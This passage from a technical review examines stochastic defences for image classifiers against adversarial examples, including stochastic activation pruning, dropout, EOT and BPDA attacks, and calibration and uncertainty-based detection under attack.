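The main experiments use ResNet-20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is FGSM, with a perturbation limit ε from 1 to 64 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Against SAP, the attacker averages the gradient of the loss over 100 random passes and moves each pixel according to the sign of that average. The attack is therefore adaptive, although it takes only one step.

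| ε | Base network | SAP-100 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 89.8% | 83.3% | −6.5 |
| 1 | 66.3% | 78.5% | +12.2 |
| 2 | 56.4% | 72.7% | +16.3 |

At ε = 4 SAP gained 12.8 points, and at ε = 16 it lost 5.2. The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images and under strong attacks, and raises it in between. Clean accuracy fell with fewer draws, and the advantage under attack disappeared with many more, so the authors chose SAP-100 as the best balance. They saw a similar trade-off in six Atari games played by a trained agent. Without an attack, SAP cut rewards by 4.5% to 65.8%, and under attack it raised them in all but one of the reported cases.

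The gain at small ε reflects real resistance only to the extent that the attacker estimated the gradient well. Dhillon and colleagues found that SAP's accuracy fell further when the attacker used more passes to estimate the gradient. With 1,000 passes, SAP was still more accurate than the base network at ε = 1 and 2.

A rough calculation shows why the number of passes matters. Suppose that a pixel's average gradient is a tenth as large as its standard deviation across passes. With 100 passes and roughly normal errors, the attacker gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time and moves the pixel the wrong way. With 1,000 passes, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. In 2018, 100 passes for a batch of 512 images took about 0.6 hours on eight graphics processors, and 1,000 took about six hours, but this only limits attackers with little computing power. The SAP paper's own tests show that the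 100-pass attack used for its main results was not the strongest available, even among one-step attacks. Later attacks defeated SAP, and the *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) discusses their history.

### Dropout and other kinds of noise

Dropout, which removes each activation with the same probability, gave the ResNet-20 almost no protection. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to a network they had already trained, and they also tested networks trained with dropout, running them both with and without it. On the already trained network, a low dropout rate left accuracy close to the base network's for small ε, but accuracy fell quickly as ε grew. The networks trained with dropout also did about as well as the base network.

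The authors suspect that training with dropout teaches a network to give similar outputs under every random mask. This may be true of networks trained that way, but it cannot explain the failure on the network trained without dropout. The worked layer suggests another difference between dropout and SAP. SAP removes 36% of the layer's activations on average. Dropout at the same rate would give every activation a relative noise of 0.75, nearly twice what SAP gives the activation of 4 and about half what it gives the activation of 1. Dropout therefore disturbs the strongest signals in a layer much more than SAP does, which would also fit the authors' remark that SAP can be added to a trained network without much loss of accuracy.

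Dhillon and colleagues also tested adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, and randomly scaling either one. None of these gave any noticeable robustness, and most did worse than the base network at most attack strengths. Applying SAP's sampling formula to the weights instead of the activations at best helped marginally at small ε, so the formula alone isn't enough. They say they do not know why SAP works and the alternatives do not.

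The paper gives no calibration results for dropout or plain Gaussian noise. If either had produced the same reliability curves as SAP without any gain in accuracy, then the better calibration would have come from softer probabilities.

### Combining pruning with adversarial training

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training set. Dhillon and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 this way, with four clean images for every image attacked at ε = 2. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.0%, far below the base network's, but fell only to 72.9%, 70.9% and 67.5% under attack at ε = 1, 2 and 4. SAP alone was more accurate at ε = 1 and 2, by 5.6 and 1.8 points.

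Adding SAP to the adversarially trained network lowered its clean accuracy slightly, to 74.1%, and made little difference at small ε, but raised its accuracy by 7.8 points at ε = 16 and 7.9 points at ε = 32. The authors describe the benefits as additive, but their figures do not fit that description well, because SAP lowered the base network's accuracy by 5.2 points at ε = 16. Its effect depends on which network it is applied to, so a result for the combination is weak evidence about pruning alone.

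### Reading the reliability curves

The calibration evidence consists of seven reliability diagrams, for ε = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each has a curve for the base network, SAP-100, the adversarially trained network and the combination of SAP-100 with adversarial training. According to the authors, the base network's curve departs from a straight line at every nonzero ε. The other three curves are close to linear and behave alike up to ε = 4, and above that the combination lies closest to the line.

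This is evidence about calibration on attacked images, which most defence papers from those years do not offer. The contrast with the base network is probably too consistent across attack strengths to be an accident of plotting. However, it is hard to tell how large the improvement was, because the text gives no ECE, Brier score or mean confidence for any model. By contrast, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence that perturbs the output scores, reports the minimum, average and maximum ECE of several random defences, though on unattacked images.

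Dhillon and colleagues call a linear curve ideal because accuracy is then proportional to confidence, but calibration requires the two to be equal. A model that is right 45% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 30% of the time at confidence 0.6 has a straight curve and is badly over-confident at both levels. "Close to linear" is therefore a weaker description than "close to the diagonal", although they presumably meant the diagonal, since they cite the paper by Guo and colleagues that defines calibration this way.

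The paper also doesn't report how many images fall in each bin, so some departures from the line may be based on very few images. A very confident network puts few predictions in the low-confidence bins, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) shows one diagram with a large deviation at that end caused purely by small numbers. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) recommends a method that sets the bins automatically and draws bands to show how far chance alone could move the curve.

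The paper's abstract says that SAP increases accuracy while "preserving calibration", and its conclusion says that SAP improves calibration. Both can be true if they refer to different comparisons. The base network seems to have been reasonably calibrated on clean images, since the authors criticise its calibration only at nonzero ε. SAP could then preserve that calibration as the attack begins, and improve on the base network under the same attack strength. But a reader of the abstract alone could take "preserving" to mean that SAP leaves calibration on clean images unchanged. That would need its own measurement, because SAP lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points. Unless confidence on clean images fell by about the same amount, the gap between confidence and accuracy must have changed.

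### What the design cannot separate

Lower confidence could explain part of the result, since averaging over passes tends to soften probabilities. The experiment does not include a comparison with a temperature-matched base network, which would isolate this effect.

Higher accuracy could explain another part. SAP recovered 16.3 points of accuracy at ε = 2, which would have shifted the difference between mean confidence and accuracy by 0.163 even if mean confidence had not changed. That is a large improvement for an over-confident network, but it lasts only as long as the predicted labels stay correct. For illustration, if SAP's mean confidence at ε = 2 were 0.75, it would look almost perfectly calibrated against an accuracy of 0.727. If a better attack then cut accuracy to 0.20 without changing mean confidence, ECE would be at least 0.55.

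The weak attack also affects the comparison between the curves. Each model is tested on images that the attacker built from that model's own gradients, which is the right test of which model is safer. But the base network's gradient is exact, while SAP's is estimated from 100 noisy passes. The two curves therefore describe different attacked images, and SAP's may be easier to classify. Dhillon and colleagues also tested SAP on attacks computed on the base network, which lowered its accuracy too, but they report no reliability curves for those images.

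Confidence and measured accuracy may not be independent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some over-confident models only appear robust, because dividing their logits by a fitted temperature significantly reduced their robustness. A defence that changes the scale of the scores can therefore change how well an attack works. Reliability curves from a single attack cannot show whether SAP did this.

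Adversarial training is another explanation for the best-looking curves. Up to ε = 4, the adversarially trained network's calibration curve was already close to linear without pruning, and adding SAP made no visible difference. This is consistent with later work. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures. Without random passes, the adversarially trained networks were consistently less over-confident on both clean and attacked images, though not always better calibrated on clean ones.

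The remaining comparison, between the adversarially trained network with and without SAP at high attack strength, is the paper's cleanest test of how pruning affects calibration, because both networks share the same trained weights. The network with SAP was closer to the line of perfect calibration there, but at ε = 16 and 32 it also classified nearly 8% more of the images correctly. If mean confidence were unchanged, that alone would reduce an over-confident network's gap between confidence and accuracy by almost 0.08. Determining whether SAP also made the confidence more informative would require both networks' mean confidence and ECE at those strengths, which the paper does not report.

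## What happens to confidence when the attack accounts for the randomness

SAP's reliability curves were measured under a one-step attack that estimated its gradient from noisy passes. A stronger attack later cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. With ten classes, the confidence of the top prediction is at least 0.1, so the ECE under that attack is at least 0.099. The actual ECE must be almost equal to SAP's mean confidence under the same attack, which nobody seems to have published.

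### Attack draws and inference draws

An attacker computes a perturbation using one set of random draws, and the classifier then answers using another. The perturbation may exploit a weakness that only the first set had. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, express this as a condition on an angle. Let f_c(x) be the score of class c averaged over the inference draws, y the true class, and δ the perturbation found with the attack draws. If the scores are linear in the input, the distance from x to the boundary with class c, measured along δ, is

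$$d_c=\frac{f_y(x)-f_c(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x(f_y-f_c)(x)\rVert\,\cos\alpha_c},$$

where α_c is the angle between δ and the direction in which the true class loses its lead over c fastest. At 90° or more, δ never reaches that boundary. The prediction survives exactly when d_c is greater than the length of δ for every wrong class c.

Suppose the true class leads by 2, and its lead shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the ideal direction, the boundary is 2 away, so an attack of length 3 crosses it. If the attack points 60° off that direction, the cosine is 0.5, so the boundary is 4 away along its path and an attack of length 3 falls short.

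Real networks are only roughly linear, but on 100 clothing images from FashionMNIST, the share that met the condition was close to the measured accuracy for small perturbations. Däubener and Fischer also prove a version for scores that curve smoothly, but it guaranteed almost nothing at larger perturbations.

The attacker can reduce the angle between the estimated gradient and the mean gradient by averaging over more passes. Suppose that the noise in one pass's gradient is ten times as long as the mean gradient and nearly perpendicular to it, as is typical when noise spreads over many pixels. Averaging k passes divides the noise by √k, so the cosine of the angle is about 1/√(1 + 100/k). The attack then has to be about 10 times as long as an ideal one with one pass, 3.3 times with 10, 1.4 times with 100 and 1.05 times with 1,000. These numbers are invented, but Däubener and Fischer found that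 accuracy fell in all their models as the attacker used more passes.

They argue that extra attack passes can't remove all of the protection, because the answering network has noise of its own and the angle never reaches zero. But their calculation shows a limit to how much this helps the defender, because the noise that widens the angle also lengthens the answering network's gradient, and the two effects cancel on average in the denominator of d_c. In the example, one answering pass has a gradient about ten times as long as the mean gradient and a cosine of about 0.1 with a perfect attack. The product of the two is 1, the same as for an average over infinitely many passes.

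The cancellation also explains why the number of inference passes hardly affected accuracy under attack. Däubener and Fischer attacked six random networks with one-step attacks that used 100 passes. Raising the number of inference passes from 1 to 100 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in five of the networks and increased it by 3.3 points in the sixth. A network with a dropout rate of 0.6 classified 47.2% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with one pass and 47.0% with 100.

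Because averaging more passes tends to lower confidence, the dropout network's confidence may be much closer to 47% with 100 passes than with one. Däubener and Fischer did not measure this.

### Expectation over transformation

An attack that averages over many draws of a defence's randomness is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against several random defences. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

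$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[p(x,r)]=\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x p(x,r)]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x p(x,r_i).$$

At each step of the attack, the attacker runs k new random passes, averages their gradients and moves the input accordingly.

An attack can overfit to a fixed set of random draws, so the draws need to be new. One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images before classifying them. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, with a perturbation limit ε of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

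The attacker must also decide what to average. Writing p_y for the probability of the true class, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. The attacker can raise the loss of the mean prediction, on the left below, or the mean of the losses, on the right:

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_y(x,r_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_i-\log p_y(x,r_i).$$

Suppose the true class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 in three passes. The average is 0.60, so the predicted label is still right. If the attacker pushes the third probability down to 0.00001, the mean of the losses jumps from 2.37 to 3.91, but the average probability is still 0.60 because that pass was already wrong. The loss of the mean prediction barely moves, from 0.510 to 0.511, so an attacker who maximises that loss instead will work on the other two passes.

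Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the loss of the mean prediction and note that averaging the loss gradients is weaker for convex losses such as cross-entropy. Däubener and Fischer point out that the two methods are the same for a linear loss, such as the margin between two fixed classes. Dhillon and colleagues averaged loss gradients in their attacks on SAP, although they scored SAP on its averaged prediction. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) uses the same form of EOT. The mean of the losses is a more natural target when the system returns a single pass, because each pass's prediction is then used on its own.

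### Masked gradients in the first SAP paper

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the network looks more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and concluded that seven, including SAP, depended on gradient masking.

They also list several signs of masking. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or attacks without access to the defence's gradients may do better than white-box attacks. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Greatly increasing the perturbation limit may barely raise the attack's success rate, and even attacks with no limit may not always fool the classifier.

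Some of these signs were already visible in the original SAP paper. Besides one-step attacks, it includes an iterative attack that moves each pixel by one level at a time on the 0-to-255 scale. Dhillon and colleagues computed the attack on SAP in two ways: from SAP's own gradients, averaged over 10 passes per step, and from the base network's gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| ε (pixel levels) | Base network, attacked with its own gradients | SAP, attacked with SAP's gradients | SAP, attacked with the base network's gradients |
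|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At ε = 4, SAP classified 76.7% of images correctly when the attacker used SAP's own gradients, but only 50.8% when the attacker ignored the defence and used the base network's gradients. An attacker who knows the weights can choose either method, so SAP's accuracy at this ε is at most 50.8%.

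The iterative attack on SAP's own gradients was also weaker than the paper's one-step attack. At ε = 1 both attacks took a single step, but the iterative attack left accuracy at 82.0% rather than 78.5% because it estimated the gradient with 10 passes instead of 100. Even at ε = 4, the iterative attack used only four steps, or 40 passes in total.

Dhillon and colleagues say that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need much more computation than attacks on the base network. This reasonably explains why the attack failed, but it also suggests that part of SAP's measured robustness came from the attack's poor estimate of the gradient.

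Tests with less gradient noise support the same conclusion. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied SAP only between two fully connected layers, so its gradients varied little from pass to pass. Ordinary PGD failed on 29.4% of attempts against SAP and 29.2% against the base network, so SAP gave almost no protection. The paper's own defence had much noisier gradients, and up to 69.7% of attacks on it failed.

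Wang and colleagues also explain that dropout and added Gaussian noise derive every random version from the same base network, so a perturbation that fools the base network is likely to fool many of the versions. This makes the base network a useful stand-in for them when crafting an attack. The same reasoning applies to SAP. The defence proposed by Wang and colleagues instead switches at random between separately trained blocks, so its versions do not share a single base network.

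### The 2018 break and the 2020 erratum

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with EOT, using 10 passes per step. They also had to fix numerical instability, because SAP divides by keep probabilities that can be close to zero. They reported that accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 4 and 8 pixel levels. Even when an attack had to succeed ten times out of ten to count, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%. They criticised the original evaluation for using only one-step attacks, but it had also included a weak iterative attack.

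Two years later Guneet Dhillon, SAP's first author, and Nicholas Carlini, who had re-implemented SAP for the attack, found that the re-implementation differed from the original defence. Their *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* explains that the re-implementation returned the output of a single random pass, whereas SAP averages several. A single pass was less accurate, so it had to draw twice as many activations per layer to reach SAP's clean accuracy of about 83%.

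The extra draws made the defence much less random. In a wide layer, an activation of average size survives about 63% of the time at the original setting and 86% of the time with twice as many draws. Its relative noise falls from 0.76 to 0.40, which makes the gradient easier to estimate. The 2018 attack therefore broke a different classifier, with less noise inside each pass and no averaging afterwards. Even if Athalye and colleagues had measured that classifier's calibration, the result would not have applied to SAP as published.

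When Dhillon and Carlini restored the original number of draws and averaged 100 passes per image, the 2018 attack stopped working and SAP kept its originally claimed accuracy. Their targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, succeeded less than half the time after more than 10,000 iterations at ε = 0.031.

In the next test, which checked for gradient masking, targeted attacks computed on the base network succeeded against SAP 70% of the time. SAP was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the base network's gradients were better for finding them than SAP's own.

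The revised attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) adapts backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for defences without usable gradients. At each step, the attacker runs the image through SAP with its random pruning, but computes the gradient as if no activation had been dropped. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it avoids the noise that dropping activations adds to the backward pass. The attack reduced SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% (±0.05 percentage points) at ε = 0.031.

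BPDA doesn't always help. Dhillon and Carlini warn that an attack often does worse with the wrong gradient than with the right one. BPDA worked here because the pruned network is similar enough to the base network that the base network's gradients point in a useful direction.

### Calibration at 0.1% accuracy

The erratum reports only accuracy, but that is enough to limit SAP's calibration. With ten classes, confidence is never below 0.1, so

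$$\mathrm{ECE}\ge 0.1-0.001=0.099.$$

There is also an upper limit. In each bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most their sum. Combining this with the earlier lower bound gives

$$\mathrm{conf}-0.001\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;\mathrm{conf}+0.001,$$

where conf is the mean confidence on the attacked images. If SAP's mean confidence were 0.5, its ECE would be between 0.499 and 0.501 for any choice of bins. This is arithmetic from the published accuracy and assumes that the confidence comes from the same averaged predictions. Nobody has measured SAP's ECE under this attack, as far as the published record shows.

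The minimum of 0.099 would require SAP to give almost equal probabilities to all ten classes on nearly every attacked image. That seems unlikely, because the attack lowers the probability of the true class but does nothing to encourage an even split among the other nine. The mean confidence is therefore probably well above 0.1, but it has not been measured.

When accuracy is this low, SAP can have a lower ECE than an undefended network under a similarly effective attack only if it is less confident. Temperature scaling could also lower confidence.

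The result is directly relevant to the 2018 reliability curves, because ε = 0.031 is about 8 pixel levels, and Dhillon and colleagues drew one of their curves at that attack strength. Their curves remain valid measurements for the one-step attack, but they don't show that SAP is calibrated under strong attack.

The erratum gives no result for SAP combined with adversarial training, which had the best-looking curve at that strength. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at the same limit. A network with 47% accuracy could be well calibrated if its mean confidence were close to 47%. However, Dhillon and colleagues combined SAP with a network trained on weaker attacks (ε = 2), so its accuracy under the revised attack could be much lower.

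Other random networks have the same problem. Feng and colleagues tested several kinds of Bayesian neural network, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. These included Monte Carlo dropout and a method that needs far more computation and that researchers treat as the gold standard. Even simple PGD attacks made the averaged predictions fail on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Earlier papers had claimed that such networks resist attack, but Feng and colleagues traced their evidence to coding errors, and the robustness disappeared when the errors were fixed. All three datasets have ten classes, so accuracy below 10% implies a minimum ECE, by the same reasoning as for SAP.

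### What a calibration result needs

The calibration of a stochastic defence needs to be measured under an adaptive attack, because a better attack can lower accuracy without lowering confidence. If the system averages its passes, the attacker should use EOT on the loss of the mean prediction. The attacker should also try the base network's gradients. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) applies a similar standard to systems that detect attacks, requiring an adaptive attack in addition to a standard one.

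Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that an attack has converged. For random defences, it makes sense to also double the number of passes per step and check that mean confidence has settled along with accuracy. But convergence alone is not enough. The targeted attack on the correct version of SAP still failed in most cases after 10,000 iterations because its gradients were poor. An attack using a different gradient broke the defence.

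It also helps to test the attack with the randomness fixed at a single draw, which makes the network deterministic. A competent attack should then usually succeed. If it fails, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack probably has a fault, which the researcher should correct before measuring anything else. Once the attack works, they suggest restoring the randomness gradually and checking that the attack becomes less successful. A calibration study could also record confidence at each stage to show whether the randomness lowers confidence on wrong answers or only makes the attack harder to compute.

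The next check is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on one network and applies them to another. For a defence added to a trained network, the obvious choice is to build them on that network without the defence. Transferred attacks should do worse than attacks on the defence itself. If they do better, as they did with SAP, the direct attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since two attacks with the same average success may fool different images. To test calibration, the researcher could keep, for each image, the successful attack that gives the wrong answer the highest confidence.

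When an attack picks the best of several perturbations, the final measurement has to use new random draws, separate from those used to pick it. Suppose ten perturbations are tested once each, and each has a 20% chance of fooling a single random pass. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is 89%, but the chosen perturbation still fools only 20% of new passes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that repeated attacks on random models require care in choosing the perturbation. It recommends averaging queries to stabilise the gradient instead of averaging the results of many failed attacks.

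The attacker's goal can also affect calibration. According to Carlini and colleagues, many untargeted attacks lower the probability of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the probability of a chosen wrong class. Both may reduce accuracy to zero, but the targeted attack could leave the model more confident in its wrong answers and so produce a higher ECE, which is why researchers should try both.

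Finally, the test should average the same number of passes as the deployed system. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge a random defence on its long-run average, and that an attacker needs enough passes to approximate this average before claiming success. This standard is sensible for comparing methods, but a calibration figure based on 100 passes may be too favourable for an over-confident system that will average only 10. An attacker's ability to submit the same input repeatedly and average the answers is a separate issue, which concerns the scores returned to users.

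Some random defences pass several of these checks. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, transferred attacks were much weaker than white-box ones, and the defence held up against an attack with 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) uses a denoising network to clean attacked images. Adding Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under PGD with EOT from 65.3% to 67.5% at ε = 8/255, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.1 points over five runs. These tests measured only accuracy, so a calibration study would still have to record the model's confidence in each attacked prediction.

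## Disagreement between random passes as a warning of attack

Averaging the predictions from random passes hides how much they differ. Several researchers have proposed using this disagreement to detect attacks, because inputs that produce it may be unlike the training data and possibly adversarial. Early tests looked promising, but stronger attacks later made stochastic networks more certain about attacked images than about ordinary ones.

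### Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Most of this work uses Monte Carlo dropout. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but this method keeps it on and records the mean and spread of the probabilities over many passes.

In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave this procedure a Bayesian reading. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights, and the training data D turn it into a posterior p(w | D), which favours weights w that explain the data well. The network's prediction averages over the posterior:

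$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s).$$

The exact posterior over a large network's weights is infeasible to compute, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution q to approximate it. Zeroing an activation has the same effect as zeroing the weights that carry it to the next layer, so each dropout pass is equivalent to drawing one set of weights from such a q. Under this interpretation, the average prediction across passes estimates the Bayesian prediction, and disagreement between passes reflects uncertainty that remains after training.

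The approximation q tends to understate uncertainty. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, explain that the usual measure of closeness penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has none, but not for missing regions where the posterior has plenty. Suppose two very different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. If q concentrates around one, the passes will agree even on inputs where the other set would give a different answer. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the data support only one answer or that q has missed the alternatives.

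### One probability, two kinds of uncertainty

The amount by which averaging raises the entropy measures how much the passes disagree:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}H(p_s)}_{\text{expected per-pass entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. Two extreme cases have the same averaged prediction:

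| | Every pass gives 50/50 | Half the passes are certain of "cat", half of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected per-pass entropy | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 bit |

The first column could describe a photograph so blurred that every plausible network assigns the classes roughly equal probabilities. In the second column, each network assigns a high probability to its own answer, but the training data do not determine which network is right. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second kind epistemic.

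A detector of unusual inputs needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of an ordinary handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Its total entropy is high, so a detector based on total entropy would wrongly flag it. They tested this by mixing pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending the pixels gives overlays that resemble no training digit, while blending the internal codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, gives plausible in-between digits. Across 3,000 halfway points, mutual information distinguished the two kinds of mixture, but total entropy did not.

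Calibration depends only on the averaged confidence, so the split does not affect it. If half the predictions in each column of the table are right, both columns are perfectly calibrated. A detector only has to rank attacked inputs above ordinary ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector usually scores ordinary inputs higher. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, so a good AUROC does not show that the scores are calibrated.

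High agreement can also accompany poor calibration in practice. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* includes a classifier whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps. Slight changes to an image left its predicted label unchanged 91% of the time, nearly as often as for a fully trained version. But the classifier's accuracy was 79% and its mean confidence was only 0.255, so its ECE was at least 0.54.

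To convert an alarm into a probability of attack, an operator also needs to know what share of inputs are attacked. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attacked inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. If 1% of all inputs are attacked, only about 14% of the flagged inputs are attacked. If half of all inputs are attacked, the figure is about 94%. An operator rarely knows this share, and the attacker can change it.

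The entropy split also shows how an attack can defeat the detector without targeting it. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, because per-pass entropy is never negative. If an attack pushes the averaged prediction to 99% for the wrong one of two classes, the total entropy is 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is at most 0.08 bits. Smith and Gal point out this limit. The detector can then work only if ordinary images produce disagreement below 0.08 bits.

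### The early evidence for detection

Li and Gal trained dropout networks on MNIST with three measures of closeness between the approximate posterior q and the true posterior, including the usual one, and compared them with an ordinary network. All the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and each dropout prediction averaged 10 passes. The first attack was a version of FGSM that lowered the probability of the predicted class, with steps of up to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The dropout networks stayed more accurate, and their total entropy kept rising as the perturbation grew. The ordinary network made wrong predictions with high confidence while the digits were still easy to read.

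The second attack pushed digits towards the class "0" in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. By the time they became confident, the attacked images looked like zeros, so the answer was arguably no longer a mistake. The lower confidence in wrong answers is favourable evidence for calibration as well as detection. However, the results cover a small network on an easy dataset, and Li and Gal measured total entropy, which cannot separate disagreement from ambiguity. They describe the results as initial and note that attacks designed to keep the perturbation small may produce images that are close to the training data and that this kind of detector would miss.

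Smith and Gal tried a harder problem, telling cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, added dropout before a new final layer and averaged 20 passes. The base network used the same weights without dropout. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. The table gives its AUROC for three attacks with a limit of 5 pixel levels, and the share of labels that each attack changed.

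| Attack | Entropy, base network | Total entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Labels changed, base network | Labels changed, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 76% | 90% |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 74% | 92% |

Only mutual information ranked attacked images above the others, and only modestly. Its AUROC was similar, between 0.53 and 0.71, at a limit of 10 pixel levels.

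The total entropy figures point to poor calibration under attack. With two classes, entropy falls whenever confidence rises, so an AUROC of 0.071 means an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in about 93% of comparisons. The table also implies a lower limit on ECE. If an attack changes 90% of the labels, accuracy afterwards is at most 10% plus the clean error rate. Since two-class confidence is at least 0.5, ECE is at least 0.4 minus the clean error rate.

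Smith and Gal concluded that better uncertainty estimates make networks more robust, but said they were not claiming that dropout alone is a convincing defence. They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones. But in their own results, all three attacks changed more labels with dropout on than with it off, at both perturbation limits.

Smith and Gal suggest that the crude approximation to the posterior is the cause. To examine this, they trained an autoencoder that describes each MNIST digit by two numbers, so they could map the dropout network's uncertainty in two dimensions. Uncertainty was sensible near the training digits, but elsewhere the map had holes where the network confidently labelled meaningless shapes. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of these holes. They left testing whether such a combination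 would also withstand attacks for later work.

### Why Bayesian averaging might resist attack

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical argument that a true Bayesian average would resist gradient-based attacks. It assumes that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss has no slope along it. Any slope that an attacker can use must point off the surface, where the training data impose no constraint. The paper proves that for every set of weights with a given slope off the surface, another set fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If both sets are equally probable under the posterior, the slopes cancel in the average.

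For example, suppose the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and two equally plausible networks have logit margins of x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂. At the point (1, 0), both have a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Their slopes in x₂ are +5 and −5, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction off the line. If the attacker moves to (1, 0.5) anyway, the margins become 3.5 and −1.5. The second network changes its answer, but the averaged prediction keeps its label at a confidence of 0.58. The mutual information rises from 0 to 0.54 bits, so the disagreement would expose the attack in this case.

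The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network is infinitely wide, its weights have independent normal priors, the prediction averages over the true posterior, and the data lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces. The slopes cancel only on average, so each sampled network can remain vulnerable. The theorem also covers only gradients at points on the data surface. In the example, the averaged probability of the predicted class decreases on both sides of the line, so an attack that starts at a random point nearby, as PGD often does, can follow a slope.

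Dropout satisfies few of these conditions, since its approximation q can miss much of the posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues say that approximations that need less computation can still give some protection, depending on their quality. They acknowledge that well-designed attacks easily fool detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty.

### Errors in the earlier experiments

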